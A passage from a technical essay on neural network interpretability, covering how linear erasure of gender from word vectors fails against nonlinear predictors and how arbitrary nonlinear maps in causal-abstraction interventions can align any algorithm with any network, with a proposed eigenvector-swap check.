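| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Erasure worked fairly well against the predictor it was designed for but hardly at all against other nonlinear predictors. Even after erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial kernel with different settings could still recover the erased information. Combining several kernels didn't help.

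Nonlinear predictors could still recover gender after linear erasure, which Ravfogel and colleagues take as evidence that the vectors encode gender nonlinearly. This is true of the gender information that remained, but a linear predictor could recover gender almost perfectly from the original vectors. So much remained because a predictor can infer a word's gender by recognising the word or its neighbours, and the edit left most of that information in place. The edited vectors still matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as before (a correlation of at least 0.387, against 0.400), and words kept most of their nearest neighbours. As in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information, hiding gender from every possible predictor would mean destroying much of the information that identifies the word.

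An RFM would very likely recover gender from these vectors too, since it adapts its kernel to whatever the eraser left behind. It could also serve as an eraser if its top eigenvectors were projected out. Refitting after each projection would show how many directions the concept occupies, and because the projection is linear, the result would already be an ordinary vector. If the label depends on the product $x_1 x_2$, the eraser should remove the whole plane, because after removing only the diagonal $(1,1)$, the size of $x_1 - x_2$ would still predict the label.

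None of this tests whether a model uses the concept, because the team didn't put the edited vectors back into a running model.

### When the map can be anything

Interventions measure the model's own output, so they seem to avoid the main weakness of probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that interventions lose this advantage once the researcher allows arbitrary nonlinear maps.

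*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for research on how networks work. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network's hidden states have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm's variables. In practice, researchers apply an invertible map to the hidden state, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, and map the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation, but the theory allows any invertible map.

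Sutter and colleagues prove that some map will then align any algorithm with any network, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

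The second assumption makes the map powerful. If every hidden state identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables from that input and, in the reverse direction, return a hidden state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

The three-unit network from the first section shows how a map can do the work. Its hidden units are $u_1 = i+j$, $u_2 = i+j+k$ and $u_3 = k$, and its output is simply $u_2$, so it never adds $u_1$ to $u_3$. But now use the coordinates

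$$z_1 = u_2 - u_3, \qquad z_2 = u_3, \qquad z_3 = u_1 .$$

For the digits 1, 2 and 3, $z_1$ is 3. If we replace it with 9, its value for 4, 5 and 6, and map back, we get $u_2 = z_1 + z_2 = 12$. This is the same output as a network that adds $i+j$ to $k$ at this point, but here the addition took place in the inverse map. That map is linear, though it isn't a rotation, so linearity alone doesn't rule out such illusions.

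Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that gradient descent can find maps like this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, the order of the names. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a nonlinear map made of eight invertible layers, the interventions matched the algorithm almost perfectly on the largest model at every stage of training, including before training. They also matched perfectly on untrained models of every other size. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. With rotations, the interventions matched the algorithm well only on the fully trained model, and how well they matched roughly followed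 the model's accuracy on the task.

On a second task, a small network took two pairs of vectors and determined whether the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With rotations, the match was much worse at the third layer than at the first, which would suggest that the network no longer used the intermediate results by then. With the nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. But one algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% with every map. The team attributes this to the limited capacity of the nonlinear map.

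No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but Sutter and colleagues give the most important qualification themselves. They prove only that a map exists, and they describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it generalised to new inputs of the same kind but failed on sentences with a different set of names, so only the test on new names revealed the problem.

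Some of the other interventions meet this standard better than an unrestricted map. The magnitude intervention assumes a nonlinear encoding, but Csordás and colleagues specified its form in advance, and it is far less flexible than a deep invertible network. Feucht and colleagues used only linear subspaces and linear probes, and intervening with probes trained only on sums changed answers about months. A map that had merely memorised its training prompts would be unlikely to transfer like that.

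An RFM could provide a similar check. Its top eigenvectors span a linear subspace, and a researcher could swap that part of the hidden state between two inputs:

$$h' = h + VV^\top (h_{\text{other}} - h),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors. Unlike DAS, an RFM never sees the model's output during training, so it can't learn a subspace that merely forces the right answer. A successful swap on new kinds of input would be good evidence that the model uses something in that subspace. A failure would be harder to interpret, since reading and steering directions can differ.
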